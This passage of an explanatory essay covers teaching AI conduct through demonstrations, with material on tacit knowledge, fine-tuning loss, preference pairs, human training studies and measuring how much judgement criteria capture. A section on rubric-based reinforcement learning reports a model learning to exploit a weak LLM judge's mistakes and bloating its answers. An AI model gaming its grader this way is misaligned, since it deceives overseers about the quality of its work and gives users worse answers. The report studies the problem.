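# Training AI behavior for situations where the right action is easy to show but hard to explain

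## Conduct that is easier to show than to describe, and how models learn from examples

Learning from demonstration is a way of training a computer system by giving it examples of the behavior its developers want instead of describing it. For a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants, a demonstration is usually a situation paired with a good reply. Demonstrations are especially useful for behavior that is hard to describe, such as comforting someone, declining a request kindly or calming a quarrel. People who do these things well often cannot explain how, though they and others recognize a good example when they see one. However, a few examples fit many different rules, and a model can copy the wording of good replies without acquiring the judgement behind them.

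Suppose a friend writes, "They laid me off today. I had to hand in my badge before lunch, and I haven't told Sam yet." One reply might be, "Oh no. And before lunch, like that? I'm so sorry. Nothing needs sorting out tonight. Do you want me around when you tell Sam?" Another might be, "I'm so sorry to hear that. Losing a job can bring up many difficult emotions. Start by updating your CV and filing for benefits, and remember that a setback is often an opportunity."

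Both replies follow the rule "acknowledge the feeling before giving advice", since the first goes on to advise leaving everything until tomorrow. The second is still much worse, because its sympathy would suit anyone who had lost any job and its advice answers a question the friend did not ask.

Refining the rule doesn't remove the need for judgement. Suppose we add "give practical advice only when asked", and the friend then mentions that the company wants a signed severance agreement by five o'clock. A good friend would say, unasked, not to sign yet, so the rule needs an exception for urgent matters. If someone else sends the same first sentence after a year of hoping for a payout, condolences are the wrong way to begin, so the rule needs another exception for people who are relieved. Each change handles the case that prompted it, but deciding whether a word like "urgent" or "relieved"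 applies takes the same reading of the friend that the rule was meant to replace.

### Knowing more than one can say

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but cannot fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea well known. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote, "There are things that we know but cannot tell," and gave examples ranging from riding a bicycle to diagnosing a disease and reading the mood in a face. He explained such knowledge in terms of attention. A cyclist relies on many small movements while attending to the ride as a whole, and someone reading a face relies on its features while attending to the mood. Turning attention to the parts spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball.

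Polanyi also drew on experiments, including one in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but picked the wrong ones when asked to identify them. Experts interviewed about their methods may likewise give confident but mistaken accounts, which are worse than no account for anyone trying to write those methods down.

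The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* describes relational tacit knowledge as knowledge that goes unspoken only because someone is keeping a secret or does not realize what the other person needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but that nobody can foresee a way to spell out the third. On this view, machines can do much of a master baker's work but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Comforting and refusing seem to depend heavily on collective knowledge, since a refusal that is civil between brothers may be rude in an office.

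"Hard to explain" can therefore mean quite different things, and it matters which one a developer is facing.

Sometimes conduct is hard to describe because nobody has found the words yet. In the 1970s Collins visited British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser and found that no scientist succeeded from written sources alone. Some builders had copied a short electrical lead from working models without knowing that its length mattered. Once someone noticed, they could explain it in a sentence. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critique of Collins's theory, objects that this was hardly knowledge, because the builders were not sensitive to the lead's length and simply reproduced it. The objection is a good one, and it applies to language models too. Close copying passes on features that nobody has noticed, both useful and useless.

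In other cases there are too many conditions to list. Whether a joke will comfort the friend depends on how close the two people are, how recent the news is, who else is reading, and so on. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that the real obstacle is how the conditions depend on one another, rather than how many there are. Cheng's example is the cook in an ancient Chinese parable who carves an ox: the best angle for the wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the previous stroke. Cheng concludes that such skill cannot, even in principle, be written down as rules. Much of the evidence is the failure of expert systems, programs of the 1980s that ran on if-then rules taken from interviews with specialists. That failure shows that the rules people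 wrote were too weak, but not that no written account could do better. Cheng's example still supports a more modest claim, that a checklist that handles each condition separately will go wrong where the conditions interact.

In other cases, an explanation exists but the learner cannot apply it. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle. To correct a lean of angle α at speed v, the rider should steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. The formula does not help a child who is learning to ride. Medical students have a similar problem when they know a textbook's list of symptoms but have never used it with a patient. Collins remarks that a robot with fast enough reactions might be able to ride by following the formula. So whether an explanation is useful depends on the learner, and one that does not help a human beginner may help a language model.

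*Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) argues that expert systems had no grasp of when breaking a rule is legitimate, whereas language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing in a way much closer to how people absorb the habits of a group. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) goes further, arguing that language models can acquire tacit knowledge, in a sense defined by the philosopher Martin Davies. Collins sees a large difference from a human upbringing in that a child learns right and wrong along with its first language, while developers try to add the moral part to a model afterwards.

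### What fine-tuning rewards

That later stage starts from a model that can already write because developers have trained it on a large body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). This model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stage.

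Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to reproduce given replies to given prompts. For a prompt x and a demonstrated reply made of tokens y₁ to y_T, training reduces this quantity, called the loss:

L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the token the demonstrator wrote, given the prompt and the reply so far. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss (using natural logarithms), and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the demonstrated tokens more probable. The sum usually excludes the prompt's tokens, so the model learns to write replies rather than imitate the people asking.

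Training on a demonstration can lower the score of a good alternative more than that of a bad one. Suppose a demonstration begins "I'm so sorry", and that after "I'm so" the model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.6, "sad" 0.3 and "glad" 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each word. The loss pushes the score for "sorry" up in proportion to 0.4, and pushes the scores for "sad" and "glad" down in proportion to 0.3 and 0.1. Although "I'm so sad to hear that" would have been a fine way to start and "I'm so glad" a dreadful one, "sad" gets three times the downward push because the model gave it three times the probability. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect as the suppression of valid paraphrases, which drives a model towards the surface form of its examples.

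Across many demonstrations by people with different habits, some of these pushes cancel, but pushes toward a shared habit add up. The loss covers every token of the reply, and its formula has no term for why the reply was good. In the better reply to the laid-off friend, the mention of Sam shows that the writer was paying attention, but it counts no more per token in the loss than the full stop after "Oh no". If every demonstrator opens with an apology, writes about thirty words and closes with a question, learning those habits lowers the loss, whether or not they made the replies comforting. Wording, tone, length and order make up surface style, which a model can copy without judging the situation. The intended skill is the ability to choose what fits the situation.

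Researchers have tried to make models imitate examples less literally. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out that standard fine-tuning treats each demonstrated token as the only correct one. Their method gives part of the credit to plausible alternatives, and it beat the methods they compared it with across ten pairings of models and reasoning datasets. Liu and colleagues trained only on tokens that the model already found fairly probable, because they found that improbable tokens are mostly replaceable phrasing. For one mid-sized model, average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 41.4% with standard fine-tuning to 52.3%, while for another it rose by a third of a percentage point. Giving the model three reference answers per question instead helped slightly on one mathematics test but lowered the score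 on a set of hard science questions from 34.1% to 33.5%.

These are mostly tests of reasoning, where the wording can often change without changing the substance. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives the example of replacing "calculate" with "determine" in a solution, which leaves the answer correct. But in a comforting message, putting "at least" in front of a sentence can ruin it, and an improbable word may be the one that shows the writer was listening. A method that skips improbable tokens could therefore discard the part of a demonstration most worth learning.

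Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's account of training small models, overstates the limits of imitation: "Imitation copies the answer key. It does not learn to grade." Verma argues that nobody can demonstrate every situation and that a perfect imitator only equals its demonstrator. Verma prefers to let the model make its own attempts and have a program check the results. This works for mathematics and code, but no program can check whether a friend feels less alone. Fine-tuned models also do apply what they learn to new requests, and Lambert reports that training on examples of instructions and responses makes this kind of generalization much more reliable. It is still an open question what a model will do in situations its examples never covered.

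### Other ways to show, and ways to tell

Few-shot prompting places a few demonstrations in the model's input before the new request, without changing the model. It is quick and inexpensive, but its effect lasts only as long as the demonstrations stay in the input.

A preference pair consists of two replies to one prompt, with a mark saying which is better. The usual way to use such pairs is to train a second model, the reward model, to give each reply a score r. From the scores comes a predicted probability that people prefer the chosen reply:

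P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a two-point lead gives about 0.88. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability, and developers then train the chat model to write replies that score well. Lambert traces the approach to problems that are hard to specify, partly because people often cannot express their own preferences.

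Pairs have an advantage over single demonstrations because only the difference between the two scores counts. Both replies to the laid-off friend say "I'm so sorry", so the pair gives no reason to think those words made one reply better. But the better reply is also shorter, ends with a question and never mentions a CV, so the pair fits "prefer short replies" as well as it fits "prefer replies that notice what this person said".

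Training also uses written instructions. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring replies, often applied by an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' replies. A specification, also called a model spec or constitution, is a developer's written description of how its models should behave in general. Both are easier to inspect and argue about than a large set of examples, but they have the same problem as the opening rule. "Acknowledges the feeling" is a natural line for a rubric on comforting, and the bad reply would earn the point. Researchers have begun to measure this loss as the articulability gap, the part of a shared judgement that can be predicted from examples but not from written criteria.

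### Three refusals and the rules that fit them

Suppose a developer collects three examples to teach a model polite refusal. In the first, a colleague asks someone to cover a shift, and the reply is, "Sorry, I can't do Saturday. I could take your Sunday instead." In the second, a neighbor asks to borrow a car, and the reply is, "Sorry, I need it all week. I can drive you to the station on Thursday." In the third, an acquaintance asks for comments on a manuscript, and the reply is, "I'm sorry, I don't have time for a whole novel. Could you send me the first chapter?"

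All three are good refusals. Each apologizes, uses fewer than twenty words and offers an alternative. Each also gives a lack of time or means as the reason, which the developer may not have noticed. Several rules fit these examples equally well but would lead to different responses to a fourth request. In that request, a colleague asks for a signature on the record of last month's brake inspection, which nobody carried out.

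| Rule that fits all three refusals | What it calls for when the colleague wants a false signature |
|---|---|
| Apologize in every refusal | An apology |
| Keep every refusal under twenty words | A quick no, with little or no reason |
| Always offer something instead | Some substitute favor |
| Say that time or means are lacking | "I can't get to it today" |
| Apologize if the request was fair, help where honest help exists, and explain as much as the stakes require | A plain no with the reason, and no apology |

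A good reply might be: "No, I won't sign it. Nobody checked the brakes, and if I signed, the crew would trust that somebody had." Adding this reply to the set rules out the first four rows.

The new example still leaves more than one explanation open, because it differs from the others in many ways at once. A model could now infer that apologies are wrong whenever safety comes up. A closer contrast would keep the Saturday shift and change only one fact, so that the colleague wants someone to work it under the colleague's name. If the right answer there is also a flat "No, I'm not clocking in as you", then safety was not the deciding feature, and dishonesty becomes the better guess. Well-chosen contrasts rule out explanations faster than more examples of the same kind. Thirty more refusals of small, reasonable favors would still fit every row of the table.

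With only the original three examples, the fine-tuning loss does not favor any of these rules, since each permits the same three replies. Which rule the model learns therefore depends on its earlier training. Polanyi saw the same gap in human teaching. Pointing at instances of a thing does not define it, so the learner has to discover, by an effort of intelligence, something the teacher could not say. A request for a false signature is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the situations the three refusals cover, so a wrong guess about the rule would first show in the model's reply to it. Learned behavior can also spread much further, into domains the examples do not cover.

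Anyone who teaches conduct through examples has to decide where to get them, and find out whether people who can't describe their own skill can still supply the contrasts that matter. They also have to find out which of the many rules that fit the examples the model adopts. A model that has only copied a manner gives the same reply to a familiar request as one that has learned the skill, so they have to test situations where the two would differ.

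## Negotiators who improved by watching and could not say how

Negotiation is a convenient skill for studying what people learn from demonstrations because researchers can score a deal. Suppose a painter and a gallery are bargaining over the gallery's commission and the date of an exhibition. The painter is leaving the country soon, so an early date is worth 80 points to the painter and a low commission 20. For the gallery, a high commission is worth 80 points and a late date 20. If they meet halfway on both issues, each side gets 50 points. If the painter accepts the high commission in return for the early date, each gets 80. Beginners often miss trades like this because they assume that whatever helps one side must hurt the other.

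*Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared four ways of teaching people to negotiate. In didactic learning, a teacher states the principles. In information revelation, learners find out what the other side cared about. In analogical learning, they compare cases to find what the cases share. In observational learning, they watch skilled negotiators. A baseline group learned only by negotiating.

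Someone who studies only the painter's case may come away with a lesson about art dealers. If they compare it with a case in which a farmer and a mill negotiate the price of wheat and the delivery date, the shared lesson can't be about art. In both cases, each side gave way on the issue it cared about less, and the learner has to find that description to answer the question.

The people who watched and those who compared cases both reached deals that were better for both sides than the baseline group's. Nadler and colleagues also collected open-ended essays to see how the negotiators understood the task. The essays strongly predicted how well people negotiated in the group that compared cases, but predicted it poorly in every other group. The watchers improved the most but were the least able to state the principles that had helped them. Nadler and colleagues suggest that the watchers had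 acquired tacit knowledge.

### How much the essays prove

The experiment does not show that watching works better than hearing the principles. "Improved most" describes only the order of the group averages, and the didactic group's results did not differ significantly from those of any other group, including the watchers and the baseline. This easily happens when one group's average falls between two others. For example, if the baseline group gained 0 points, the didactic group 3 and the watchers 5, and only gaps of 4 or more were statistically significant, the watchers would differ significantly from the baseline, but the didactic group would not differ significantly from either.

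The essays may also have been a harder test for the watchers than for people who compared cases, who had practiced putting a principle into words during their training. A watcher might write "stay calm and ask plenty of questions" and still be able to explain, if someone pointed to the moment in the film, why the negotiator gave way on one issue and held firm on another. Questions about particular moves would be a fairer test. If the watchers failed those too, they would be much more like the people in Polanyi's shock experiment, who picked the wrong syllables even when asked directly.

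The case for tacit knowledge has to rest on the watchers as a group making good deals but writing thin essays. The weak link between their essays and their deals doesn't strengthen that case, because the link was also weak in the didactic group, whose members had just been given the principles. Those members probably had the opposite problem and could repeat a principle without being able to use it. And if nearly all the watchers wrote thin essays, the essays would have varied too little to predict who made better deals.

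Even then, the watchers might have learned a routine instead of a skill, such as the habit of offering packages ("you take the commission, I take the date") without seeing why it works. The habit would raise their scores on any task that rewards trades, much as Collins's laser builders got a working laser by copying a lead whose length they had not noticed. A negotiation in which the habit is a mistake would test this. If the gallery also wants an early exhibition, a negotiator who has learned to find out what the other side wants will discover this and argue about the commission separately, while one who has learned only to offer packages will give up the commission for a date the gallery would have granted anyway.

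### Training that both shows and explains

Nadler and colleagues compared showing with telling, but workplace trainers usually combine them. In behavior modeling training, which spread through industry in the 1970s, trainers describe a set of behaviors and show a person using them well, either on film or live. The trainees then practice and receive feedback, and the trainers help them use the behaviors in their jobs. Companies use this method to teach conflict management, interviewing and assertive communication, as well as technical skills such as using software.

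Paul Taylor, Darlene Russ-Eft and Daniel Chan published a meta-analysis of this training in 2005, pooling 117 studies with more than 4,200 participants. *Benefits of Training and Development for Individuals and Teams, Organizations, and Society* (Aguinis and Kraiger, 2009) gives its main results as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The value was around 1.0 for knowledge, both of facts and of how to do things, and 0.27 for behavior on the job. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person would know more than about 84% of untrained people but do better on the job than only about 61% of them. Results varied a great deal from study to study.

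Some of these studies compared people before and after training but had no untrained control group. Partly for this reason, *Training*, a summary by the non-profit foundation ScienceForWork, rates the evidence for cause and effect as only moderately strong. The foundation also notes that the training worked less well for social skills than for technology skills, and suggests that social skills may be more complex and vary more between situations.

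Trainees developed more skill when trainers accompanied demonstrations with "rule codes", short phrases saying what to do and why. ScienceForWork gives the example "Listen and respond with empathy to reduce defensiveness", which is better than "listen empathetically". A trainee who knows the purpose has a reason to stop if sympathetic responses are making a colleague angrier. Rules also worked better than exact scripts, according to QIC-WD's *Behavior Modeling Training*, a summary written for child welfare agencies, because a script may suit only some situations. Trainees learned less when the trainer presented the points during the demonstration instead of before or after it.

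Comparisons like these are mostly between groups of studies, and trainers who write good rule codes may also run better courses in other ways, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Still, the findings suggest that explanation can help even with conduct that people learn by watching. A rule code for empathy leaves out most of the skill, but it can help the learner notice the relevant part of a demonstration.

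### Adding a bad example

The same meta-analysis found that training carried over to the job better when trainees saw bad examples as well as good ones. An experiment in *Effects of Stimulus Variability on Trainee Outcomes* (Baldwin, 1988) shows in more detail what effects bad examples might have. Baldwin taught 72 undergraduates assertive communication, which means expressing one's needs and opinions directly without threatening or punishing the other person.

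Every trainee attended a two-and-a-half-hour session, received six written learning points and put them into their own words. Each then watched four showings of short films featuring the same character. In one scenario he asked a car dealer to redo a poor brake repair, and in the other he refused to lend a friend his car. Baldwin filmed each scenario twice, once with the character handling the conversation well and once badly, and randomly assigned the trainees to four groups.

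Right after the session, the trainees had to act out the good version of the brake conversation exactly as they had seen it. Four weeks later they came back for a filmed role-play of a new situation. Then, believing the study was over, they met a friend of the experimenter who was supposedly raising money for research by selling magazine subscriptions. The offer cost $72.50, more than most students would want to pay, and the seller followed a fixed script that kept pressing them to buy. Baldwin recorded these conversations, and raters scored the students' replies without knowing which films each student had seen.

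| Films shown | Copying the good brake conversation | Handling the seller four weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Good brake conversation, four times | Best | Lower |
| Good brake conversation and good refusal, twice each | Second best | Lower |
| Good and bad brake conversation, twice each | Lower | Higher |
| Good and bad versions of both scenarios, once each | Lower | Higher |

Trainees who had seen bad examples scored lower on copying and higher with the seller. This difference in training accounted for about a quarter of the variation in copying scores and 23% of the variation in scores with the seller. Seeing a second scenario made no difference with the seller. The third group in the table had never seen anyone refuse a request, but it handled the seller better than the second group, which had watched a good refusal twice. Seeing one conversation go both well and badly apparently taught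 trainees more about standing their ground than watching a good refusal did.

As with the three refusals in the previous section, someone who watches only the good brake conversation cannot tell what made it assertive and what was just how that actor talks. The bad version has the same actor, dealer and brakes, so whatever differs between the two is more likely to be what made the good one assertive. The third group copied the good conversation less exactly than the second group, though both had seen it twice, perhaps because the third group was paying attention to the difference between the versions rather than to the words.

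One reason for caution is that Baldwin had predicted that variety in general would help, and treated the separate analysis of bad examples as exploratory. Another is that the raters used a written scale of assertive responses, so a graceful refusal of a kind not on the scale would have scored low. A bigger problem is that the filmed role-play, held the same week as the encounter with the seller, showed no difference between the groups. Baldwin suggests that the camera made people nervous, or that they had no reason to try hard when nothing was at stake. Both explanations are plausible, but he proposed them after seeing the result.

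Other studies are less favorable. *When Wrong is Alright* describes a 1986 study in which Russ-Eft and Zucchelli's training company taught 20 adults to listen with understanding and to resolve issues with others. Half saw two good examples, and half saw a bad one followed by a good one. The two groups differed only slightly in what they remembered and how they performed. With so few people, the study would probably have missed a moderate benefit, and it measured performance in filmed role-plays, where Baldwin found no benefit either. Russ-Eft and Zucchelli conclude from related academic studies that mixing good and bad examples helps when the key behaviors are subtle or ambiguous, and that people who see only bad examples can neither remember nor perform the right behavior.

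QIC-WD recommends using both good and bad examples to teach skills that people must adapt to different situations, and good examples alone where there is only one correct way to do something. Comforting, refusing and calming are all skills that people must adapt.

People can also learn from bad examples they produce themselves. In error management training, instructors encourage trainees to make mistakes and think about what caused them. A later meta-analysis, which Aguinis and Kraiger also report, found that this worked better (d = 0.44) than steering trainees away from errors or letting them explore without encouraging mistakes. The advantage was larger on tasks that required trainees to adapt what they had learned than on tasks resembling the training.

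### What carries over to language models

Close contrasts can help a model for the same reason they help people, but a person watching the bad brake conversation knows it is bad and does not try to reproduce it. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning would make bad replies more probable if developers added them to the training set. Developers have to mark the bad reply as bad, for instance by putting it in a preference pair.

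The gains from watching are harder to carry over to AI training, because people bring their own attention and motivation to a demonstration. Baldwin's training followed the psychologist Albert Bandura's account of learning by observation, in which the watcher has to notice what matters, remember it, be able to do it and want to do it. People attend more to experts and to those whose behavior gets results, whereas the fine-tuning loss weights a skilled demonstrator's words and a clumsy one's equally unless developers select or reweight the examples. The students facing the magazine seller already wanted to keep their money, so the training only had to give them better ways to do it.

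Practice may matter as much as watching. In *Incremental effects of modeling and performance feedback in teaching decision-making counseling*, Wallace, Horan and colleagues compared three ways of teaching 54 trainee counselors: a traditional course, the course with a filmed demonstration, and the course with both the demonstration and elements of microcounseling, in which trainees practice one small skill at a time. The last version was significantly better than either of the others in both the original study and a replication. Supervised fine-tuning includes no such practice, because the model doesn't produce its own replies and learn from how the other person responds.

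Unlike Nadler's watchers, a language model trained on thousands of books and articles about negotiation can write a good essay on trading concessions before it sees any demonstrations. It may explain the principles well and still negotiate poorly, so a good written explanation would be weak evidence that the demonstrations had taught the skill. Accurate imitation would also be weak evidence. In Baldwin's experiment, the trainees who copied the film most faithfully tended to do slightly worse with the seller, and a developer who tested only how well trainees copied the films would have picked the wrong ones.

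## Measuring how much of a judgement can be put into words

The people who learned negotiation by watching could not write down the principles behind their deals, but someone else might have been able to. To find out how much of a judgement can be put into words, researchers have to compare the best written account they can get with what can be learned from examples of the judgement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for opinions about stories, jokes, research papers, computer code and similar work. None of its tasks involves comforting someone, declining a request or calming a quarrel.

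### Three ways to predict a verdict

Spangher and colleagues divide a preference for a text X into four parts:

P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X)

V is what a program can check, such as whether a code change passes its tests. A is what an LLM judge can score from a written criterion, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud. T is shared preference that neither captures, and ε is noise and purely personal taste.

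T can't be observed directly, so it was estimated using three predictors. The first uses only programs, and the second adds written criteria. The third, the full model, is a language model trained directly on texts and people's verdicts on them, with the criterion scores as extra input where they helped.

They scored each predictor by its AUC. Pick one text that people preferred and one that they did not, at random. The AUC is the chance that the predictor ranks the preferred text higher, so 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 is perfect. The articulability gap is then:

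gap = AUC(full model) − AUC(programs and written criteria)

In predicting upvotes on stories posted to a Reddit writing forum, the full model scored 0.792 and the written criteria scored 0.665, a gap of 0.127. Chance is 0.5, so the criteria captured 57% of the full model's improvement over chance (0.165 of 0.292).

The data, called CreativePreferences, contain 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, arranged into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields. About 16 million of the judgements are individually recorded decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest come from vote and engagement totals. Spangher and colleagues collected existing verdicts from editors and reviewers who accepted or rejected work, experts who chose prizewinners, and crowds who voted. This avoids asking people for opinions they would not otherwise have formed, but the verdicts can depend on much besides quality. Citation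 counts, for example, partly measure attention.

### Finding criteria and removing false clues

A gap means little if the written criteria are poor, so most of the work went into finding good ones. In one of the four discovery methods, a language model reads texts and their verdicts and proposes criteria that would separate the winners from the losers. It then reads the texts those criteria misclassified and proposes more. Another method finds patterns inside a neural network that track the verdicts, and a language model then describes what the texts showing each pattern have in common.

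Each proposal became both a program and a question for an LLM judge. The researchers revised the wording until further changes stopped helping, had the judge score every text, and trained a model to combine the most useful scores. They tested the result on texts they had not used in the search.

The full model could also look better than it should by picking up clues unrelated to quality. For instance, if horror prompts attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes, a model may learn to favor the word "I". One test for such spurious features is to scramble the words of each text. If a criterion meant to measure pacing still predicts the verdict after scrambling, it must be measuring something else, such as length or vocabulary. Another test is to compare texts within the same genre, period or length band and check whether the feature still predicts the verdict. A language model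 then judges whether the remaining features concern the work itself or only its circumstances.

To check the tests, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and disguised the mark as a criterion about "typographic closure after the punchline". The tests detected the disguised criterion.

After identifying a spurious feature, the researchers deleted it from the texts, compared only texts that shared it, or subtracted its estimated effect from the predictor's score. Subtracting the effects of 70 features lowered the full model's AUC for story upvotes from 0.792 to 0.737, still well above the written criteria's score. For research paper acceptance, however, the full model's AUC fell from 0.777 to 0.654, just below the criteria's 0.668. The full model stayed ahead of the criteria in only three of the 13 tasks tested this way.

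Spangher and colleagues consider the other ten results uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality that correlates with a spurious feature. For example, a longer story may be better because it is longer. This is a fair defense, but the test still doesn't confirm the gap in those tasks.

### Estimating the value of criteria nobody has found

No matter how long the search ran, someone could object that one more round would have found the missing criterion. To answer this, the researchers estimated how many criteria were still missing with capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet caught. If nearly every animal in a new catch already has a tag from an earlier one, few untagged animals are left.

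Suppose the last round of a search produces 20 proposals, and 8 of them have never come up before. The estimated chance that the next proposal will be new is μ = 8/20 = 0.4. Suppose also that the search has so far raised the AUC by G = 0.03. The criteria already found account for 60% of what the search tends to propose, and the undiscovered ones for 40%. If the undiscovered ones are worth no more, share for share, than those already found, they can add at most:

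G × μ/(1 − μ) = 0.03 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.02

For story upvotes, the actual figures were G = 0.015 and μ = 0.367, which gives a bound of 0.009. That would raise the written criteria from 0.665 to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

The bound fails if the search rarely proposes an important criterion. As a check, the researchers stopped their searches early at various points and compared the bound with the gains from later rounds. They report in an appendix that the bound held at 18 of 30 stopping points, but they write in a footnote to the main text that it held at all 30. Most failures came early, and the bound held in 13 of 16 cases from the third round on.

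A more serious problem is that other search methods found criteria theirs had missed. Adding criteria from published methods run separately, along with the bound, cut the average unexplained share across 13 tasks from 38% to 21%. For the BBC's most-read articles, the gap disappeared. Their claim that more criteria would not close the gaps therefore seems too strong in general, though it fits the stories well.

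### Stories, papers and jokes

The table gives results for seven of the tasks, before the extra criteria from other methods.

| Verdict to predict | Programs and written criteria (AUC) | Full model (AUC) | Share captured by programs and criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for a story | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of a research paper | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Acceptance of a research paper | 0.668 | 0.777 | 61% |
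| Upvotes for a joke | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Whether an agency answers a public comment | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Accepted answer to a coding question | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Accepted answer to a mathematics question | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |

Creative writing and academic peer review had the largest gaps, with about 39% of predictable preference unexplained on average. The figure was about 14% for code and 12% for mathematics. Even in code and mathematics, people judged more than correctness, since programs that checked the mathematics barely predicted which answers would be accepted.

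Spangher and colleagues had expected humor to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but the criteria captured about 85% of the predictable preference. Two of the strongest criteria for jokes were how shareable a joke is and how well it misdirects the listener before the reveal. Programs alone captured only about 30% in a typical humor task, so applying the criteria still required a judge able to tell good misdirection from bad. Naming what makes a joke work is also much easier than writing a joke that works.

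Gaps tended to be larger when more people took part in the verdict (the correlation was 0.46 across 28 tasks), and crowd votes left more unexplained than experts' choices did. The researchers connect this with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a group. But the number of people largely depends on the type of verdict, since one person accepts an answer while a crowd votes on a story. These verdicts differ in many other ways that could also explain the gaps.

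Disagreement between groups can also look like tacit knowledge. When the researchers pooled four Reddit communities for long-form writing and discussion, written criteria predicted moderators' removal of posts with an AUC of only 0.606, compared with 0.889 for the full model. When they fitted the same criteria to the books community alone, the AUC rose to 0.837. The communities evidently cared about different things, so no single set of weights suited them all. Fitting subfields separately in eight other tasks did not close the gap, so disagreement between groups explains only some of the cases.

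### Optimizing the written part

The unexplained part matters most when developers use written criteria to choose or train a model's replies. Spangher and colleagues first looked at choices people had made among several human-written texts. When the full model and the predictor based on the criteria picked different research papers, the full model's pick was the highly cited one 4.4 times as often. For stories, the ratio was 1.5 to 1.

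They then had language models write stories and answers, and ranked each pool with both predictors. The text that the full model ranked first was at about the 70th percentile of the criteria's ranking, while the text that the criteria ranked first was only at about the 60th percentile of the full model's. For one prompt about a necromancer, the criteria ranked first a scene between a master and an apprentice, with plenty of dialogue and a clear payoff but a score of zero for voice. The full model ranked first a first-person account with a strong voice and no dialogue.

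The researchers conclude that selecting by written criteria loses unstated preferences. The result suggests this, but no person judged the generated texts, and some asymmetry would be expected because the full model can learn what the criteria measure as well as what they leave out. The researchers also did not train a model to score well on the criteria.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did take that step in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each medical or scientific question had its own rubric. When a weak LLM judge scored the replies, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited on medical questions, the share that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%.

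A strong judge removed most of those errors but exposed a problem with the rubrics. In the medical run, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of prompts, but judges of the same class without the rubric preferred the original model's replies on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

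Mahmoud and colleagues tentatively attribute this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics they analyzed went to things a reply should contain, and under 9% to errors or content it should avoid. Listing the facts an answer needs is much easier than listing all the ways it can become bloated or misleading. A rubric for comforting someone could easily have the same imbalance, and a model could then earn more points just by writing more.

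But "too long" and "factually wrong" are not hard to put into words, so better rubrics might have prevented much of this damage. The experiment shows the harm of leaving things out of a rubric, whether or not they could have been written in. All the judges were also language models, and Mahmoud and colleagues ran the training only once in each setup.

### When a model explains the expert

Spangher and colleagues say that the gap "is not shown to be tacit knowledge as a person holds it" and that they reached their interpretation only by ruling out other explanations. No expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, so we don't know whether a good editor would have supplied what the automatic search missed or done worse.

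*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested experts' explanations against a model's in an experiment on mathematics tutoring. It used conversations in which a child in grades one to five had just made a mistake. The conversations came from *Bridging the Novice-Expert Gap via Models of Decision-Making* (Wang and colleagues, 2024), which included a reply to each by a novice tutor and another by an expert. Wang and colleagues had also interviewed four expert tutors and drawn up a three-step guide: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. The second and third steps each offered about ten options, such as "provide a hint".

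Cho and colleagues gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking. It produced eight steps, each with a short explanation, including acknowledging the student's effort, asking probing questions and encouraging another attempt. They tested the guides on people who had never tutored mathematics. Each group of 85 to 99 people read one guide or none, then replied to five student mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

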